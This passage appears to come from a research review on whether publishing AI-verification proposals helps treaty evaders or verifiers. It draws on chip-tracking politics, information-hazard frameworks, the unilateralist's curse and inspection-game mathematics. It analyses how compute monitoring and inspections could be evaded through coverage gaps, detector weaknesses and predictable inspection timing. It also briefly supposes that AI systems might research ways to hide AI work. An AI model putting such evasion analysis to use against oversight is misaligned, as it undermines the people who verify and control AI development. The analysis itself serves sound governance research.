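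Geopolitechs considers the summons mainly a response to American plans for location verification. A week earlier, the White House's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring location features on AI chips to enforce export controls. But Chinese officials had other reasons to discourage purchases. On 21 July the Ministry of State Security had warned about backdoors in foreign chips and suggested using domestic ones for sensitive work. The Chinese research firm ICwise said the regulator was also reminding companies not to rely too heavily on one chip, according to Tech Edition's *Nvidia’s H20 chip faces growing distrust in China amid alleged backdoors* (2025). The American proposals may have caused the suspicion or given Beijing an argument for a policy it already wanted.

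The suspicion could have cost Nvidia sales in China, which had provided 13% of its revenue in the previous financial year. A formal security review could have stopped operators of critical infrastructure from buying the chips, as happened to the American memory-chip maker Micron in 2023. In August an account linked to Chinese state television called the H20 unsafe, again citing the tracking bill.

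Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, denied that the chips had backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argued against adding any. He warned that a kill switch would create a single point of failure for hostile actors to exploit (Sun, 2025). According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, he cited as a cautionary example the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government encryption device with built-in access for the authorities. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but Ball makes essentially the same one.

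### Chip tracking in Congress

Sponsors introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server company Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, unnamed sources expected the Senate's annual defence bill to include it, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Banks's office. But on 10 November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) still described its inclusion as only possible. If Congress passes the bill, the Commerce Department will have 180 days to implement the main requirements, according to Legis1.

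Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether the tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told Foster the company could meet them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, Newsroom America reported. Even if Foster is right, this shows only that Nvidia could add tracking and does not confirm the Chinese regulator's suspicion about chips already on sale.

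The bill may also work against one of its own goals. Lawmakers declare in the House Rules Committee's draft of the *Chip Security Act* that American technology should be the foundation for AI around the world. Foreign customers who think Washington can track their chips may be less willing to build on American technology, and more likely to believe that Washington can also switch the chips off. Ball expects further controls on hardware to give rival countries more reason to develop their own hardware.

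### Publishing a tool and deploying it

A government that wants to monitor dissident researchers needs power over their employers much more than it needs Scher's paper. Monitoring software is already on sale, and AI companies already screen conversations. Much of the difficulty in verification research is convincing a distrustful foreign government that the checks are complete and honest, which a government spying on its own people doesn't need to do. Scher's claim of small counterfactual impact is therefore plausible for this kind of misuse.

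A paper could do more harm by making an agreement more likely, because governments might then install monitoring tools they would otherwise never have installed, and a later government could misuse them. The size of the paper's influence matters less here than Scher's argument implies, because the same influence produces the benefit. Let p be the amount by which the paper raises the chance that governments adopt an agreement and its tools, V the value of the agreement, q the chance that someone then misuses the tools, and H the harm if they do. By this route, the paper's expected benefit is pV and its expected harm is pqH, so the benefit is greater whenever V exceeds qH, whatever the value of p.

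A small p therefore makes a bad proposal less harmful but cannot make it worth publishing. To defend publication, Scher would have to argue that the agreement is worth more than the misuse it makes possible. The answer will differ between tools. Whistleblower channels have a low q, while screening every AI conversation could have a high q, especially in a country with weak courts.

More detail can help, because q depends on the safeguards. A reader can get the idea of monitoring researchers' devices from one sentence, but needs much more explanation to build a version that reports only violations and that inspectors cannot redirect. Scher mostly leaves that work to future researchers. An author worried about misuse therefore has a reason to publish the safeguards in full.

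In the H20 dispute, the proposals did harm without being deployed, because Chinese officials could cite them as grounds for distrust while the bill was still in committee. The proposals were probably more alarming than any academic paper because the lawmakers and the White House had the power to turn them into requirements. But the regulator also cited experts. Researchers who write about chip tracking can make their work harder to use as grounds for distrust by clearly distinguishing what existing chips do from what engineers might add.

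## Would evaders learn anything new, and how is that weighed against the benefit?

The other harm in Scher's impact statement is that evaders could use verification research as a guide. Almost any detailed proposal will teach some evader something, so premise 3 is easy to accept. It is harder to estimate the uplift, meaning how much a publication raises an evader's chance of success or saves them time or money. That depends on what the proposal reveals and how much its readers already knew.

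### What a proposal can reveal

The boundaries of a rule are the least sensitive information. Companies can't obey a compute threshold unless they know what it is, so governments have to publish it, even though everyone then knows how far they can go. Ansari notes that developers can make a model more capable in ways that a limit on training computation may miss. Fine-tuning, for example, typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training. Using a loophole like this doesn't break the rule, so better detection would not help. Legislators have to change the wording, as California's did by counting fine-tuning towards the threshold, and they are more likely to do so if someone has explained the problem in public.

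Details of how a detector works are more sensitive. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel (2010) ask when governments should release information that might help terrorists. They imagine that the chemical swabs used at airports routinely miss one class of explosives. Terrorists would need a lot of research to discover this, so the government should keep the swabs' standards secret. Trains carrying dangerous chemicals near the US Capitol are different, because anyone can see them and discussing them openly reveals little. Shapiro and Siegel's rough test is whether an outsider could notice the weakness by looking or find it with a targeted internet search.

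Scher's short entries on detectors contain little that an outsider could not find elsewhere. Baker and colleagues analyse possible attacks on several mechanisms, along with countermeasures, so their paper reveals more. (The section "What happened when weaknesses in AI verification were published?" covers how much it helps to know a detector.)

A proposal can also reveal places or activities that no detector covers, such as the small clusters that Scher mentions. An evader can't easily observe these gaps, because they depend on what the verifier can see. But an evader who relied on the published estimate that investigators can usually find facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents would be gambling that intelligence agencies do no better.

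Finally, some papers collect evasion methods in one place. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres and discusses how someone might evade them. A table summarises the evasion techniques for the five methods that need no consent from the suspected state. The entries are only a few words long, and most would be familiar to anyone who has followed sanctions-busting or secret weapons programmes. But the table lists them together and matches each to the check it is meant to defeat. Wasil and colleagues want other researchers to go further by running red-teaming exercises to find ways around a verification regime and then develop countermeasures.

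Scher's catalogue ranks the mechanisms within each group by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits and leaves out the least promising ones, though it has no table of this kind. Negotiators can use the ranking to see which checks are most worth building, and evaders to see which ones to worry about.

### Would evaders have known anyway, and can verifiers respond?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a general way to judge whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find in software after giving its maker time to fix them. Shevlane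 and Dafoe doubted that those arguments applied to AI.

The first factor in their framework is "counterfactual possession", meaning whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from one another. The second is whether they could understand and apply what they read. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what an author publishes. An original insight helps skilled people who had nearly reached it themselves, while ready-made code helps people who could not have written it.

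Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that attackers can sometimes exploit defensive knowledge, such as the design of a detection system. Verification proposals contain many such designs.

For defenders, the framework's factors are whether they already had the knowledge, how many people would work on a solution, whether one exists, and how hard it would be to spread. Software flaws can often be fixed and the fix spread easily, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Physical systems can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a flaw in the master-key systems used in large buildings, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system, building by building. Publishing nuclear engineering knowledge helps defenders even less, since the blueprint for a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude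 that publishing AI research would be bad for security in a significant fraction of cases. They exclude the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether to publish.

Flaws in a verification scheme are easier to fix if the proposal is published before anything is built. A design on paper can be revised like software, but once manufacturers have built a check into millions of chips, fixing it could be as slow as changing locks. Most of the mechanisms that Scher and Baker and colleagues describe have not been deployed, so publicizing a flaw can still help people fix it. Gaps in coverage are harder to fix, because small clusters stay difficult to find however many people read about them.

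Shapiro and Siegel give an example of a successful fix. Two researchers, Wein and Baveja, used published data on fingerprint readers to study US-VISIT, an American border programme meant to keep known terrorists out of the country. They found that terrorists could exploit the way it handled poor-quality prints, and that checking more fingers in those cases would improve its performance even if the terrorists knew exactly how it worked. The programme began adopting a version of this change. Its managers had not consulted the right experts in private because they had never considered that anyone might game the system this way.

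In Shapiro and Siegel's model, the government and the terrorists are both searching for weaknesses, and releasing general information speeds up both searches. The greater the government's advantage over its opponents in finding and fixing weaknesses, the more likely release is to be worthwhile. Shapiro and Siegel expect governments usually to have this advantage, because terrorist groups have few analysts. A state that wanted to hide an AI project might have more analysts than the whole field of AI verification, so their optimism only partly applies to publishing verification proposals.

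### What Scher's three violators would gain

Scher's three kinds of violator differ greatly in what they already know. The table gives a rough judgement of what each could gain from a published proposal.

| Information | Covert state project | Established AI company | Poorly resourced researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule boundaries | Almost nothing, since the state helped negotiate the rule | Little, and it needs them to comply | Little, since the rule is public |
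| Detector workings | Some, if inspectors use the published design | Some, though it may already host the detector | Little without the skill to apply them |
| Gaps in coverage | Some, as an outside estimate of what rivals can see | Little while its chips are declared | Possibly a lot |
| Collected evasion methods | Little, since its agencies have their own | Some, for staff new to deception | Some, mainly by saving research time |

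States have hidden weapons programmes for decades, so a state with a covert AI project would learn little from reading that whistleblowers are dangerous. It might learn more from a new technical analysis of a sensor. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that many governments running disinformation campaigns could reproduce a published result, but few might have had the original idea.

An AI company knows its own code, staff and chips better than any inspector. Companies that generally obey the law are more likely to test the limits of a rule than to run a secret laboratory, and publishing how a check works can deter them. Under one of Scher's mechanisms, researchers would register their plans with the verifier in advance. If inspectors later found banned research, either the verifier had misclassified the plan or the company had bypassed registration, which would itself be a flagrant violation.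 A company that understands this knows it would struggle to plead ignorance.

The poorly resourced researchers are the most likely to be in the Goldilocks zone, at least for gaps and collected lists. But Scher expects them to make slow progress unless they find a fundamentally new approach to AI. Some may not even hide, since a researcher who breaks the rules for ideological reasons might publish the results online.

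*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives a rule of thumb for such mixed audiences. If the likely wrongdoers are few and sophisticated, authors can widely share easily discovered hazards, because those wrongdoers probably know them already. If the wrongdoers are numerous and unsophisticated, even an easily discovered hazard can be risky to publicise, because many of them would never have found it. AI verification is closer to the first situation today, because frontier AI needs so many chips, but it will move towards the second if better algorithms keep reducing the number needed. The paper advises authors to consider how hazardous their information will become as well as how hazardous it is now.

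### Putting harm and benefit on the same scale

The harm that a paper adds by helping evaders can be written as a product:

Added harm = P(rule in force) × P(evasion attempted) × uplift in P(success) × loss

P stands for probability, and the loss is the damage that a successful evasion would do. The benefit has a simpler form:

Benefit = rise in P(working rule) × value of that rule

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that governments adopt the rule and a 30% chance that someone then tries to evade it. Suppose also that the paper raises the evader's chance of success by 2 percentage points, and that a successful evasion destroys as much value as a working rule creates. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.06 percentage point increase in the chance of a successful evasion, so publication is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a working rule by more than that. If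 the paper instead raises the evader's chance of success by 30 points, it has to raise the chance of a working rule by more than 0.9 points.

| Illustrative case | P(rule in force) | P(evasion attempted) | Uplift | Publication pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible future rule, small uplift | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.06 points |
| Possible future rule, large uplift | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 points |
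| Possible future rule, evasion certain | 0.1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.2 points |
| Existing rule, evasion certain | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 2 points |

A workshop paper might plausibly have a 1 in 1,700 chance of making the difference between a working rule and none, though a 1 in 110 chance is much harder to believe. Scher's conclusion is therefore reasonable if publication helps evaders only a little, but nobody has measured how much it helps them.

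The third row may be more realistic than the first. Scher informally estimates that making frontier AI research illegal would cut total effort on it to 1–10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. With tens of thousands of people in the field today, even 1% would equal the effort of hundreds of researchers, so someone would probably try.

The last row is closer to chip exports, where the rule exists and smugglers are already breaking it. A paper on detecting smuggled chips has to do far more good to justify giving evaders the same help than a paper on research restrictions that may never exist. It may also do that good more easily, because officials can use it at once.

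The assumption that loss equals value favors publication. Baker and colleagues point out that a state which takes care while others don't may face the same hazards from foreign AI and end up with a weaker AI industry. Successful evasion could therefore leave the honest side worse off than if it had never signed. If the loss were three times the value, every figure in the last column would triple. But the uplift can also be negative, because a paper that leads to a fix like the one for US-VISIT lowers evaders' chance of success.

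### Many small contributions

If Scher's paper is acceptable because it helps evaders too little to matter, the same argument could be made for each later paper. Suppose fifty papers each raise an evader's chance of success by 0.002. With the probabilities from the first row, each paper's benefit offsets its harm if it raises the chance of a working rule by 0.006. Together, the fifty papers raise the evader's chance by 0.1, so they must raise the chance of a working rule by 0.3 to offset the harm. If every paper helps negotiators equally, the benefits add up along with the harms. But the first five papers might give negotiators most of what they need, while the other forty-five go on helping evaders.

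Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, describes a similar process in biology as a tragedy of the commons. Every citation of an already public hazard makes the dangerous details easier to find, even though citing it seems almost harmless. Esvelt says such details are available online but deliberately gives no references.

Growth in total risk is hard to notice when the baseline keeps shifting. Many AI companies now assess "marginal risk", the difference between the risk from their product and some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they have no shared baseline. If developers always compare a new model with those already available, overall risk could grow exponentially, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Authors who compare their papers only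 with the existing literature can overlook a similar buildup of risk.

Shevlane and Dafoe think an author should disregard the arguments that someone else will soon publish the same thing and that a paper adds only a little to existing work. Instead the author should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They do let authors consider the chance that attackers would discover the knowledge themselves.

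This affects premise 4. Shevlane and Dafoe would accept the argument if Scher's counterfactual impact is small because spy agencies already know how to hide a project, but not if it is small because other papers already cover the same ground.

An author who follows their rule alone, however, may achieve very little. If a competitor publishes the same ideas a month later, withholding the paper has delayed the benefit and prevented almost no harm. The rule works best when a whole field adopts it.

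Some small contributions are also more hazardous than others. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. One piece is less hazardous if many others are still missing, and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. For a covert AI project, the hardest pieces are probably chips, skilled staff and loyalty, which no verification paper supplies. But a paper that solved an evader's hardest remaining technical problem would be more hazardous, even if it were short.

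### Collecting what was already public

Finding and combining public facts takes work, and a catalogue like Scher's saves evaders that work. Esvelt gives the example of a team that assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from commercially made DNA. Specialists already knew this was possible because other scientists had assembled far larger genomes. Most people would not have connected those earlier results to dangerous viruses before news articles about horsepox explained the link.

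Research on other kinds of sensitive information suggests the same. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026), on the ethics of studying sensitive material that people have exposed in online paper archives, warns that automated searches can make hard-to-find material easy to find. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes a chatbot helping to design surveillance systems. Much of the content was probably already available in manuals and forums, but a chatbot can combine it, adapt it to the user's situation and answer follow-up questions. The paper argues that this may increase the practical risk, but leaves a comparison with ordinary web search to future work.

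Drawing attention to a danger can also give people the idea of exploiting it. Lewis and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioterror programme. Al-Qaeda got the idea from seeing that its enemy was afraid, and needed no secret data.

So collecting known weaknesses in one place does help evaders, and authors can't dismiss that by showing that every item had a citation. But a complete list may help the verifier more, because the verifier has to deal with every weakness, while an evader needs only one that works and gains little from reading about the rest. This supports publishing lists of weaknesses that verifiers can fix much more than lists of those they can't.

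### Learning the same thing sooner

A paper could help evaders by revealing a weakness earlier, even if they were certain to discover it eventually. The harm depends on when the rule comes into force. Suppose they would have found the weakness on their own in three years. If the rule comes into force in five years, they will know about it by then anyway. If it comes into force in two, publication gives them an extra year to exploit it.

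Early knowledge of a verification plan can do harm even before any rule exists, because hiding a data centre is easier before an agreement begins than afterwards, when inspectors are tracking new chips. An evader who learns early which facilities would escape notice could build one before signing. This risk comes mostly from knowing about gaps in coverage. Early knowledge of how a detector works is less useful, because the verifier can still change the design.

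Verifiers gain time too, and they probably need it more, since they have to develop equipment that both sides trust. If a flaw is published five years before a treaty, engineers have five years to remove it, but if it is published a month after inspectors start work, the evader may have the advantage until the next generation of hardware.

### Authors judging their own work

Scher alone wrote the catalogue and judged it safe to publish. Such self-review is normal in science but is a weak safeguard. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, recalls how researchers who had made flu viruses more dangerous responded to criticism. They relied on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities and general arguments for pursuing knowledge, and they naturally defended their own field. Career incentives also encourage publication. Lewis and colleagues remark that universities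 seldom grant tenure for papers that researchers chose not to publish.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee, often with a named external reviewer, should decide what to withhold. Its members would sign a form stating who could misuse the work, how likely and serious the harm is, and whether removing some details would reduce it. Scher's impact statement doesn't discuss removing anything.

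Honest and unbiased authors can still publish too much as a group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who can each take an action alone and who all want what is best for everyone. Each person estimates the action's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. A harmful action will then happen if even one person overestimates its value enough to go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

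For example, suppose several research groups separately discover the same weakness in a detector, and publishing it would do net harm, valued at −1. The groups' estimates of this value are correct on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1. Each group then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good. The chance that at least one of N groups makes this mistake and publishes is 1 − (1 − 0.16)^N. That is about 50% for four groups, 58% for five and 82% for ten, even though a large majority of the groups would usually oppose publication.

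A group can correct for this by publishing only if its estimate of the value is above zero by some margin. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best margin for a case in which the action is as likely to be good as bad and its true value varies as much as the errors do. Each group should publish only if its estimate is more than 0.54 when there are two groups, or more than 1 when there are four. Bidders at an auction do something similar when they bid less than their own estimate, because the winner is likely to be the person who overestimated most.

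The groups could also take a vote or talk to each other, though explaining the weakness to other groups already spreads knowledge of it. If they can do neither, each group can imagine how a vote would go and act on the result.

Critics think the curse matters less than this suggests. Bostrom and colleagues concede that deferring to the majority might not have made history go better. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. Another post, *rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, objects that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw that affects all agents, however they reason. A group that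 applies the right margin has already allowed for the curse.

Armstrong accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often catch the errors. A chemist who optimistically recommends a molecule as a drug does little harm, because years of testing will follow. The curse matters most for rare disasters, new technologies and areas with little regulation, and Armstrong thinks future AI combines all three.

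Armstrong's point about later checks applies differently to the two risks in Scher's impact statement. Governments can still reject a tool Scher proposed if it is too easy to abuse, but nobody can take back anything Scher revealed that helps evaders. The curse is therefore a stronger reason for caution about evasion than about misappropriation.

Authors in this field don't make fully independent estimates. Several of them attended the same United Nations roundtable or have written papers together. Close contact makes it less likely that one badly mistaken author will publish alone. But it doesn't correct an error they all share, and people who have chosen to work on verification may all overestimate how much good another proposal will do.

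### If an AI can work out the evasion

Evaders may come to need published guidance less, because AI systems can search for information and combine it themselves. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy, argues that search agents such as ChatGPT's Deep Research make it much easier to gather and analyse large amounts of online information, even for people without technical skills. Such an agent could probably assemble much of Scher's catalogue from the same precedents. Scher also expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Those systems could presumably also research ways to hide AI work.

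When evaders can ask an AI system to look up evasion methods, a paper that only collects known methods helps them less. The paper's benefit is also smaller, since a negotiator could ask the same system for a list of verification methods. But a new analysis of a detector's weakness would give every such system something new to retrieve, so original work could still help evaders when another compilation would not.

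AI may also change who benefits from publication. Skilled evaders would rely less on papers because their AI systems could discover the same weaknesses unaided. Less skilled evaders could ask an AI to explain a technical paper and adapt it to their circumstances, which they could not have done alone. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the Goldilocks zone would move towards people with fewer resources. There are more of these people, which is a reason for more caution under Lewis and colleagues' rule of thumb.

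Evaders cannot reliably work out from public sources which sites inspectors plan to visit or how they have set an alarm. As AI makes everything else easier to work out, such facts become relatively more valuable to evaders, so an author with inside knowledge of a working system has more reason to be careful than one who writes from the literature.

Researchers could measure some of this. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* describes uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without help from an AI model. A similar study could give two teams the same AI tools and ask both to plan an evasion, but let only one team read the verification paper. The difference in their success would estimate the uplift, which Scher had to judge without such a test. The organisers would have to keep the teams' plans confidential, because a plan that worked would be more useful to an evader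 than the paper.

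## When does secrecy make verification stronger?

Evaders gain most from facts they can't work out for themselves, such as which site inspectors will visit next. Cryptographers' rule about which facts to protect dates from an 1883 article on military ciphers by the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. Petitcolas writes in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of key, and that designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system".

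The principle is about design and doesn't require anyone to publish. An army may keep its cipher machines secret, provided its messages would stay safe if the enemy captured a machine. This matters because an army can change a stolen key overnight, but replacing every machine could take years.

### What is the key in a verification system?

The random choice of what to check is the best example in verification of a key, meaning a secret that its owner can easily replace after a leak. In Cankaya's design, the verifier picks which records to examine only after the network taps have recorded commitments to all the data. The prover can know how the taps work and how many records the verifier samples without knowing which ones will be checked. If the list of chosen records leaks, the verifier draws a new one.

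Keeping a test's content secret gives weaker protection than keeping a cryptographic key secret. After a leak, someone has to write new tests, and a prover who has seen several old ones may guess what comes next.

Unlike a cryptographic key, some secrets can't easily be replaced once they leak. If evaders learn that small clusters are hard to find, the verifier can't swap that gap for one they don't know about. An intelligence agency that loses its only informant inside a covert project may never recruit another. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system that relies on such secrets is badly designed. But Scher expects intelligence work to be among the most effective methods against covert projects, so verifiers will probably have to rely on some such secrets.

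### Swire's model

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) tries to work out when secrecy of this kind is justified. He starts from two slogans that can't both be right everywhere: "there is no security through obscurity", from computer-security experts, and "loose lips sink ships", from the Second World War. He proposes asking separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. This gives four cases, shown here with examples from AI verification.

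| | Helps evaders a little | Helps evaders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps verifiers a lot** | Open source: a design that nobody has built yet | Information sharing: a repairable flaw in installed equipment |
| **Helps verifiers a little** | Public domain: the compute threshold in a published law | Military: the sites that an intelligence agency is watching |

Secrecy works best against a first attack. Attackers who can probe a defence easily and often will learn how it works whether or not anyone publishes it, and Swire argues that this is usual for firewalls, mass-market software and encryption algorithms. Swire's model includes a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a blog post on a draft of Swire's paper, identifies surveillance as a case where secrecy helps the defender a great deal.

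Secrecy probably protects a verification method for longer when evaders can't safely test it. Probing a live inspection system is dangerous because any failed attempt may bring a penalty. But an evader who can buy the same detector, or who has one installed in its own data centre, may be able to test it in private as often as it likes, so hiding how the detector works will probably not help for long. An intelligence method could stay secret for much longer, because an evader whose project survives can't tell whether the agency missed it or is still watching.

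Dave Aitel, who worked at the security company Immunity, disagreed with Swire's view that computer security and physical security don't necessarily differ. Aitel (2004) argued that people notice when someone steals a chair but may not notice when someone hacks their computer. Verifiers, likewise, may never hear about the evasions that succeed, so they can't count on experience to reveal a flaw. This makes outside researchers who look for flaws more valuable, whether they publish what they find or report it privately.

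### What a published weakness costs

A simple inspection game puts numbers on the damage. Suppose a prover gains g from a violation that goes undetected and loses f if the verifier catches it, while complying is worth 0. The verifier carries out a check with probability p, and a check finds the violation with probability d. The chance of getting caught is then p × d, and the expected payoff from violating is:

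(1 − pd) × g − pd × f

Complying is at least as good when this is zero or less, which rearranges to:

pd ≥ g / (g + f)

Let g = 1, f = 4 and d = 0.8. The right-hand side is 0.2, so p must be at least 0.25. At p = 0.25, a prover who broke the rule would go uncaught four times in five, but the penalty is large enough that breaking it still isn't worth the risk.

Now suppose someone publishes a weakness that halves d to 0.4. The verifier has to double its checks, raising p to 0.5, or governments have to raise the penalty from 4 to 9. If neither happens, the evader's chance of escaping rises only from 80% to 90%, but the expected payoff from violating rises from 0 to 0.5. A modest uplift can therefore tempt a prover who would otherwise have complied. This means the chance of attempted evasion and the uplift can rise together, although they are separate factors in the formula in "Would evaders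 learn anything new, and how is that weighed against the benefit?"

Extra checks can't always make up for a weakness. If a flaw pushes d below 0.2, this verifier can't deter the violation even by checking constantly, because p cannot exceed 1.

Repeated checks help against long violations. If a forbidden training run lasts 100 days and the verifier has a 1% chance of detecting it each day, the total chance of detection is about 63%. Halving the daily chance reduces the total to about 39%. But these figures assume that the daily checks are independent. If the evader has found a blind spot, every check may fail for the same reason, and repeating them would not help.

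Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, derive a similar condition from a more elaborate model of nuclear inspections. Inspections deter violations if the chance of missing one is small enough, or if the sanction is large enough relative to the gain from a violation. The sanction and the gain are hard to estimate for a foreign government, but in several of their games the best random timing for a fixed number of inspections doesn't depend on either.

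Deterrence depends on how likely a prover thinks it is to be caught. A secret weakness therefore doesn't reduce deterrence until an evader discovers it, while an effective check that is kept secret does little to deter evasion, although it may still catch people. This gives a verifier reason to advertise the checks that work and keep quiet about those that don't, but evaders can work this out too and may study whatever the verifier avoids mentioning.

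### Announcing the odds but not the sites

Suppose a company has four data centres and the inspectors can visit one each month. If they announce that they will choose the site by lottery, p is 0.25 at every site, which in the example above is just enough to deter a violation. If they instead announce that they will visit the third site, p becomes 1 there and 0 at the other three, so the company can do its forbidden work at one of those without any risk.

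Announcing the odds of inspection can actively help the inspector. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, describe an inspector who acts as a "leader" by announcing a strategy and committing to it, and argue that this role is a natural one for inspectors. Avenhaus and Krieger add that the other side can't do the same, because nobody who intends to break a rule can openly say so.

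A small case of the game in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that the benefit comes from the commitment. The verifier has one inspection to use in either of two periods, and the inspection always detects a violation in the same period. The prover wants to violate once, with g = 1 and f = 4 as before, and can see whether the verifier has used the inspection. The verifier loses 1 if the violation goes undetected. Suppose it loses 0.5 if the violation is detected, because the inspections have still failed to prevent it.

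If the verifier makes no commitment, it will want to save the inspection whenever it expects the prover to comply in the first period, and the prover can exploit this. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy, the prover violates in the first period with probability 2/3, and the verifier's expected loss is 2/3.

Now let the verifier commit to a lottery that calls for an inspection in the first period with probability 1/6, and otherwise in the second. Violating in the first period is worth:

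5/6 × 1 − 1/6 × 4 = 1/6

Waiting is also worth 1/6 to the prover, because there is a 1/6 chance that the verifier uses up its inspection in the first period and cannot inspect in the second. If the verifier raises that chance very slightly, the prover prefers to wait and complies in the first period. The verifier's expected loss then falls from 2/3 to about 1/6, even though it inspects in the first period with almost the same probability as in the game without commitment.

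Von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel" whose probability the prover can verify but whose next result it can't predict. In the game, provers comply while the verifier has inspections left, but once the inspections run out, they violate as often as they want. A treaty that allowed only a few visible inspections a year could therefore become much weaker towards the end of the year.

*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that, in a wide class of games, a player who commits to random odds can expect at least as good a result as in any equilibrium of the same game without commitment. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that commitment has no effect in a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is exactly the other's gain, so the inspector neither gains nor loses by announcing the odds. They expect commitment to matter where false alarms are unavoidable, because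 it may then induce compliance that the inspector couldn't otherwise get. This is relevant to AI verification because a reader of Cankaya's draft expected false alarms to be one of its main problems.

A strict commitment to the lottery would prevent a verifier from sending inspectors to a site that a whistleblower has just reported. *Commitment versus Flexibility* analyses this trade-off for enforcement authorities that cannot commit in advance to a plan for every contingency. A verifier could avoid much of the problem by publishing a minimum inspection probability for every site and reserving the right to add inspections. The minimum would still deter violations, and provers couldn't predict the additional inspections.

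### Equipment that both sides can inspect

A secret design is much harder to use in verification equipment than in an army's cipher machine, because the equipment has to satisfy the prover and not only the side that uses it. Nuclear arms control has faced an extreme form of this problem. Inspectors may need to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it, but the owner can't let them learn how the warhead works. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Barak, Glaser and Goldston, 2014) calls this a paradox.

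*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), an earlier version of Glaser, Barak and Goldston's work, sets out what each side has to check. The host, who owns the warhead, must make sure the equipment gives away no secrets. The inspectors must make sure it works as designed and displays genuine measurements, because it will probably stay with the host between visits and the host could tamper with it. Both sides therefore need to know the design, the host to rule out spying and the inspectors to rule out a fake result.

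Older systems used an "information barrier". The instrument measured a warhead's classified properties but showed only a green or red light. Both sides had to trust the electronics between the measurement and the light, and the barrier made the equipment more complicated, which made it harder for either side to check.

Glaser and colleagues propose a method that never records the sensitive information in readable form. In their marble example, a host wants to prove that two bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. The host prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of a pair. The inspector chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. The host then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and the inspector counts the totals. If the totals are equal, the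 bags almost certainly held the same number, but the inspector can't work out that number without knowing how many marbles were already in the buckets. If the host had made one pair unequal to hide a difference between the bags, there would be only a one in ten chance that the inspector left that pair until last.

For warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. The host secretly preloads two detectors with the "negative" of the image that a genuine warhead should produce. A genuine warhead fills in the negative and leaves a featureless result, which the inspectors can study freely. The inspectors randomly assign one detector to a warhead already known to be genuine and the other to the warhead being tested. A host with a fake would have to preload the detectors differently and hope that the inspectors matched each one to the right warhead. The chance of a match is one in two for each round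 and one in 32 for five rounds, and slides by Glaser (2015) put the inspectors' confidence after five rounds at 95%. In the 2012 computer simulations, which used a highly simplified model of a warhead's plutonium core, the method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium.

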